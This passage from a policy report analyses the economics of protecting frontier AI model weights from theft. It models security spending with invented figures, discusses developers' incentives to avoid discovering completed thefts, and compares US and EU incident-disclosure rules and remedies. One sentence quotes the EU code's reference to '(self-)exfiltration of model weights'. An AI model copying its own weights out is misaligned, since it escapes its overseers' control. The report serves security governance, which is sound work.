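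The timetable in M-26-14 gives some support to the idea that monitoring is quicker to add than buildings or chips. Vought gave CISA 90 days to publish technical guidance and agencies another 320 days to reach the Advanced level, which is less than 14 months in total. That may be optimistic. GuidePoint Security, which has services to sell, says most agencies never reached the top level of the previous rules. M-26-14 also exempts national security systems, which are probably the government systems most like an SL5 network.

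### What developers disclose

Security staff from leading developers contributed to the SL5 draft. Its acknowledgements list Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, OpenAI's chief information security officer and a former chief information security officer at Google DeepMind. Thiergart and colleagues caution that the people listed don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

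Developers' public commitments are more modest. Those described earlier, to defend against crime syndicates and insiders, roughly match SL3. In 2024, RAND observed that developers' policies linked security to a model's risks but didn't yet contain concrete plans for security measures. The SL5 Task Force says current best practice doesn't reach SL5, and thinks developers will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

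No frontier developer appears to publish its tested detection rates or how it divides its security budget between prevention and detection. Neither RAND nor the SL5 draft recommends a division. RAND's closest guidance is on the size of the whole security team. It suggests 24 people or 5% of all employees, whichever is larger, at SL3, and about 100 people or more at SL4. For a company with more than 2,000 employees, the SL3 figure is already above 100. A survey of other companies' budgets wouldn't show how best to divide a budget either, because it would cover what they buy but not whether it stops spies.

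Experts and companies also have reasons to favour particular answers. The SL5 Task Force exists to promote SL5, and a developer may prefer commitments it can already meet. The SL5 draft allows a company's own security chief to certify its facilities, but whether this gives meaningful assurance is listed as an open question. Nobody has compared theft rates at developers that follow these lists with rates at those that don't, and any such comparison would miss undetected thefts.

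Some claims are easier to check because checking them doesn't require catching a spy. An outside auditor could measure how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, repeat the smuggling tests, and count the people who can copy the weights. RAND limits that number to 20 at SL3.

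## Disclosure law and market studies: who pays for an undiscovered theft

Whether a developer acts on expert advice depends partly on who would bear the losses from a theft. The example has so far assumed that the hypothetical developer bears the whole $10 billion loss, but much of it could fall on other people, such as the victims of cyberattacks that the thief plans with the stolen model. If nobody discovers the theft, those victims can't sue over it, regulators can't fine the developer for it, and customers have no reason to leave because of it.

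### Losses that fall on others

Economists call such costs *externalities*. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a report by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, warns that because of externalities, companies may rationally spend less on security than would be best for society.

Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou added external losses to the basic investment model in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, a paper in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015). They split the loss from a breach into a private part, which the company bears, and an external part, which others bear. A dollar of security lowers the chance of a breach by the same amount as in the basic model, but the company counts only the savings on its private losses.

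Applied to the invented developer, with the same prevention curve as before, this gives:

| Share of the loss the developer bears | Its best spending on prevention ($ million) | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected loss to everyone ($ million) | Spending plus that loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 448 | 0.11 | 548 | 995 |
| 50% | 287 | 0.15 | 775 | 1,062 |
| 20% | 145 | 0.24 | 1,225 | 1,370 |
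| 10% | 73 | 0.35 | 1,732 | 1,805 |
| 3% | 0 | 0.60 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

A developer that bears 20% of the loss spends $145 million and loses its weights about once every eight years, instead of once every 18 years. The developer saves money, but everyone together is $375 million a year worse off. The 20% is also invented, because nobody has measured the real share.

Gordon and colleagues concluded that outside losses raise the socially best investment by at most 37% of the expected outside loss. That limit holds for the ceiling on spending, but the best spending itself can rise by more. If the developer's own expected loss were only $100 million a year, its first dollar of prevention on the same curve would just break even, so it would spend nothing. If others stood to lose another $100 million, the socially best spending would rise to $41 million, or 41% of the outside loss.

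The gap is much wider if prevention works only above a threshold. In the earlier example, where the first $800 million makes no difference to a state, the best amount to spend was about $1.25 billion. A developer bearing 20% of the loss would spend nothing, because its own expected loss is only $600 million a year.

### When finding a theft costs the finder

When part of the loss from a theft falls on others, the developer's best spending on detection falls proportionally more than its best spending on prevention. With a stop probability of 0.5, a developer that bears the full loss does best to spend $385 million on prevention and $76 million on detection. If it bears only 20% of the loss, those amounts fall to about $138 million and $12 million.

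Those figures include only the thefts that an alarm stops. In the earlier example, a late alarm was valuable because it let the developer take a $1 billion precaution that averted $5 billion in losses. If the developer bears only 20% of the loss, the precaution saves it $1 billion, which is what the precaution costs. The developer therefore gains nothing from discovering the theft, even though society gains $4 billion.

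Discovery also has costs of its own. The developer may have to pay investigators and lawyers, report the theft to regulators and explain it to customers. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer, in *SEC Adopts Mandatory Cybersecurity Disclosure Framework for Public Companies*, warned that disclosure rules bring companies more scrutiny and greater reputational, enforcement and litigation risks. Suppose these costs come to $300 million, another invented figure, whether the alarm is early or late. With a stop probability of s, an alarm is then worth this much to the developer, in millions of dollars:

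2,000 × s − 300

This is positive only if s is above 0.15. For a completed theft, s is zero, and discovering it costs the developer $300 million. A developer therefore has a reason to buy detectors that can interrupt a theft, but not to search old records for a completed one.

If this developer spends $145 million on prevention, the chance of a theft in a year is about 0.12. A year-end search with a sensitivity of 0.5 would find one in about 6% of years. The search would be worth about $245 million a year to everyone together, but it would cost the developer about $18 million a year on average, even if the search itself were free.

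The developer can avoid that cost without hiding anything, by keeping logs for only 30 days, giving its investigators other work, or accepting the first innocent explanation for an alert. Companies also do these things for ordinary reasons, such as saving money, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the developer was deliberately avoiding finding out about a theft.

### What the rules require

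Disclosure law could counter this incentive, but most of the current rules start to apply only once a company knows something.

The SEC (2023), the US stock market regulator, requires public companies to disclose cyber incidents that are material, meaning important to investors. According to Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023), a company must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, not of discovering it. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay".

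Jenner & Block explain in *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* that a company can't put off deciding whether an incident is material just because its investigation is still going on. The SEC gives the example of an incident affecting a company's "crown jewels", where the company may know enough to decide before it has all the facts. Frontier weights seem to fit that description. But materiality depends on what matters to investors, so the $8 billion that the theft costs other people counts only if it also affects the company.

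The rule also doesn't bind privately owned developers. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity* notes that a company may delay disclosure on national-security grounds, which could well apply to a theft by a state. The rule itself may change, since the SEC is overhauling its disclosure requirements and expects to finish some of the new rules in early 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026).

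California's frontier AI law, SB 53, counts unauthorised access to model weights or their exfiltration as a "critical safety incident" only if it results "in death or bodily injury", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). If a spy service copies the weights and nobody is known to have been hurt, this part of the law requires no report. When it does apply, the developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, or 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

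Another part of SB 53 covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which can include more than $1 billion in lost property. The harm must involve a frontier model itself acting, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight. Someone could argue that this covers a theft of weights by autonomous AI agents, but it would be much harder to argue that it covers a theft by human spies.

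New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An earlier version went further and listed unauthorised access to model weights as a reportable incident, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says that version required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so an incident could be reportable even if nobody had been hurt.

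The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same injury condition as California's law but a stricter deadline. The developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has. A company can't delay the deadline by declining to draw the obvious conclusion, though it can still avoid learning the facts. The maximum penalty for a large developer that fails to report is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, far less than the $300 million that discovery costs in the example.

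The EU comes closest to requiring companies to report a silent theft. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, and a voluntary code explains how they can comply. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", whether or not it causes injury. The five days start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" is enough to require a report.

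It is unclear whether the code's wording covers ordinary espionage. It applies when the involvement of the model "led to" the breach, and it isn't obvious that a model has led to a breach when someone copies its file. The brackets in "(self-)exfiltration" suggest that the drafters meant to include thefts by people as well as escapes by the model.

| Rule | Does a theft with no known injury count? | What starts the clock | Time to report |
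|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | yes, if it matters to investors | the company decides the incident is material | 4 business days |
| SB 53 | generally no | discovery of the incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | generally no | a determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| EU code | probably yes | awareness of the model's involvement, including reasonable suspicion | 5 days |

Suppose the invented developer's search raises an alarm on day 0, and investigators conclude on day 10 that a theft is more likely than not and confirm it on day 40. Under the EU code, the developer should probably report by day 15. Under the SEC rule, a public company might have to decide whether the incident is material well before day 40. Under the two state laws, the developer might never have to report. None of the four reporting deadlines would have started to run if the developer hadn't searched.

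Some duties in the rules apply even if a developer doesn't know about a theft. California and New York require large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and how they identify critical incidents. Signatories to the EU code must look for incidents in police reports, news and research papers, and give the people responsible for these risks enough money and staff. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the AI Act's explanatory text, calls for adequate cybersecurity throughout a model's life. But none of these rules sets a minimum sensitivity for detectors or a minimum frequency for log searches.

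Knowing about a theft also limits what a developer can say in public. Both state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that has never looked for a theft can sincerely say it knows of none, but a court might not find the statement reasonable if the developer deliberately avoided looking.

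### Share prices and notification laws

The cost of disclosure is easier to study for ordinary breaches. Researchers compare a company's share price after a breach is announced with the price they would expect from the wider market's movements. *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches* (Campbell, Gordon and colleagues, 2003) made this comparison for 43 breaches. Share prices fell by about 5% when intruders had reached confidential data, but did not fall significantly after other breaches.

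Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, whose detection game was described earlier in this report, studied 66 breaches in *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (2004). The companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value, or $1.65 billion each, within two days of the announcement. Both samples are small and date from the early years of online business, so the percentages are poor predictors of what an AI developer would lose today.

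For a developer deciding whether to look for a theft, the more useful comparison is between breaches that companies disclosed and those they withheld. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) reports that share prices fell by about 0.7% after attacks that companies disclosed themselves, and by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders revealed attacks that companies had withheld.

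If a company simply compares the two figures, disclosure is cheaper than silence only when the chance of exposure is above 0.7/3.6, or about 19%. In the invented example, one theft in ten becomes public, so silence would cost 0.36% on average and disclosure 0.7%. The comparison is rough, because companies seem to withhold the more serious attacks, which would probably have hurt the share price more in any case.

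A fall in the share price isn't purely a cost of disclosure, because investors may be learning about damage the company had already suffered. For a developer worth $500 billion, a 0.7% fall is $3.5 billion, but only part of that loss would come from having found the theft.

Notification laws require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their data. American states adopted these laws at different times between 2002 and 2009, and Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used the differences in timing to study whether disclosure reduces harm. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6.1% on average.

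Customer data differs from model weights in ways that make both kinds of study hard to apply:

- People whose data is stolen can protect themselves, for example by cancelling a bank card. Nobody can cancel a stolen model, although a government that hears of the theft can prepare for its use.
- Fraud leads many victims to complain, so companies expect some thefts to come out and researchers can count the harm. A state that uses weights privately may leave nothing to count.
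- Stolen customer data mostly harms customers, while stolen weights also take away part of the company's lead over its rivals. Investors might therefore react more strongly to a theft of weights.

The share-price studies also leave out breaches that never became public, and a change in shareholders' wealth doesn't measure losses to outsiders. The studies support the claim that disclosure can be expensive for a company, but they can't show how much a developer would lose by announcing a theft of weights.

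### Why a developer might want to know

A developer also has commercial reasons to look for a theft. Finding an old theft may save the next model if the intruder is still inside. Suppose the next model is worth as much as the last, and losing it would cost the developer $2 billion. Discovery, at a cost of $300 million, then pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a second theft by at least 15 percentage points. A reduction that large seems plausible when an intruder has kept access for a year, but not when the thief left long ago or used a flaw that the developer has since fixed by chance.

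*Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms*, a survey study, found that concern about a large loss from a breach was one driver of companies' security spending. But the study assumes that private companies tend to underinvest in security, and a general fear of loss could lead them to spend on prevention as easily as on detection.

The earlier cases are mixed evidence on whether developers look for thefts and disclose them. Google searched its old records and found Linwei Ding's uploads, while OpenAI told its staff but not the public about the breach of its internal forum. Developers have been quick to accuse Chinese companies of distillation. Such an accusation hurts a developer less than admitting to a break-in, and may win it political support.

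A developer could spend too much on prevention from society's point of view. If a state would accept any developer's frontier model, better security at one may only send its spies to another, so part of the spending moves the theft without preventing it. Detection, by contrast, benefits rivals if the developer shares what it finds, because its warning can help them find the same intruder.

So a developer probably has little incentive to stay ignorant of an intruder who is still active, but a strong incentive to stay ignorant of a theft that is over. A developer that is close to its rivals and earns most of its money from having the best model would have more reason to look for intrusions than one that sells mainly through long contracts.

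### Remedies

Fining the developer after a theft would make it pay for the losses that fall on others. In the example, an $8 billion fine after every theft would raise the developer's best spending on prevention from $145 million to $448 million. But if only one theft in ten is discovered, the fine would have to be $80 billion to have the same effect, which would bankrupt most companies. Fines that large encourage prevention but discourage detection, unless outsiders do the searching, because finding a theft would ruin the developer.

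By contrast, a *safe harbour*, which protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports a theft, lowers the cost of discovery. Cutting that cost from $300 million to $50 million would lower the stop probability at which an alarm pays for itself from 0.15 to 0.025. It still wouldn't give the developer a reason to look for a completed theft, because finding one would still cost it money.

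Existing legal protection is narrow. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues Final Rule on Cybersecurity*, filing late is not by itself securities fraud, but the SEC refused to protect companies' judgements about whether an incident is material. California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which limits the damage to a developer's reputation. Keeping an incident secret at first can also help security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* describes an industry group's concern about making companies announce incidents they haven't yet contained. A confidential report to a government avoids that problem.

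A safe harbour should cover the act of reporting but not the poor security that let the thief in. If the safe harbour also halved the developer's $2 billion loss from a theft, the developer's optimal spending on prevention would fall from $145 million to $73 million.

Mandatory logging supports detection at a modest cost and removes one easy way for a company to stay ignorant of a theft. Under a fixed budget, though, the money for storing logs might come out of prevention. Someone also has to read the logs, so a logging rule would be more useful with a duty to search them at set times and whenever a government shares signs of a new hacking campaign.

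Outside audits can help with both prevention and detection, since auditors can test the limits on outgoing data as well as the alarms. They also make it harder for managers to avoid bad news. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final RAISE Act dropped third-party audits, along with protections for whistleblowers, who could reveal a theft that managers wanted to ignore.

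With public funding, a government pays for the benefits that go to everyone other than the developer. To get the developer to spend $448 million a year on prevention, the government would have to cover 80% of the cost, or about $358 million. Such funding is easiest to justify for measures an inspector can check, such as a secure building or a hardware limit on outgoing data.

Paying for searches would be far cheaper. The year-end search costs the developer an expected $18 million or so a year and is worth about $245 million to everyone combined. A government could pay for the search and give the developer $20 million a year for allowing it, whatever the search finds. A developer that ran the search itself could take the money and look only where it expected to find nothing, so the searchers should work for the government or an independent body and be tested regularly with staged thefts.
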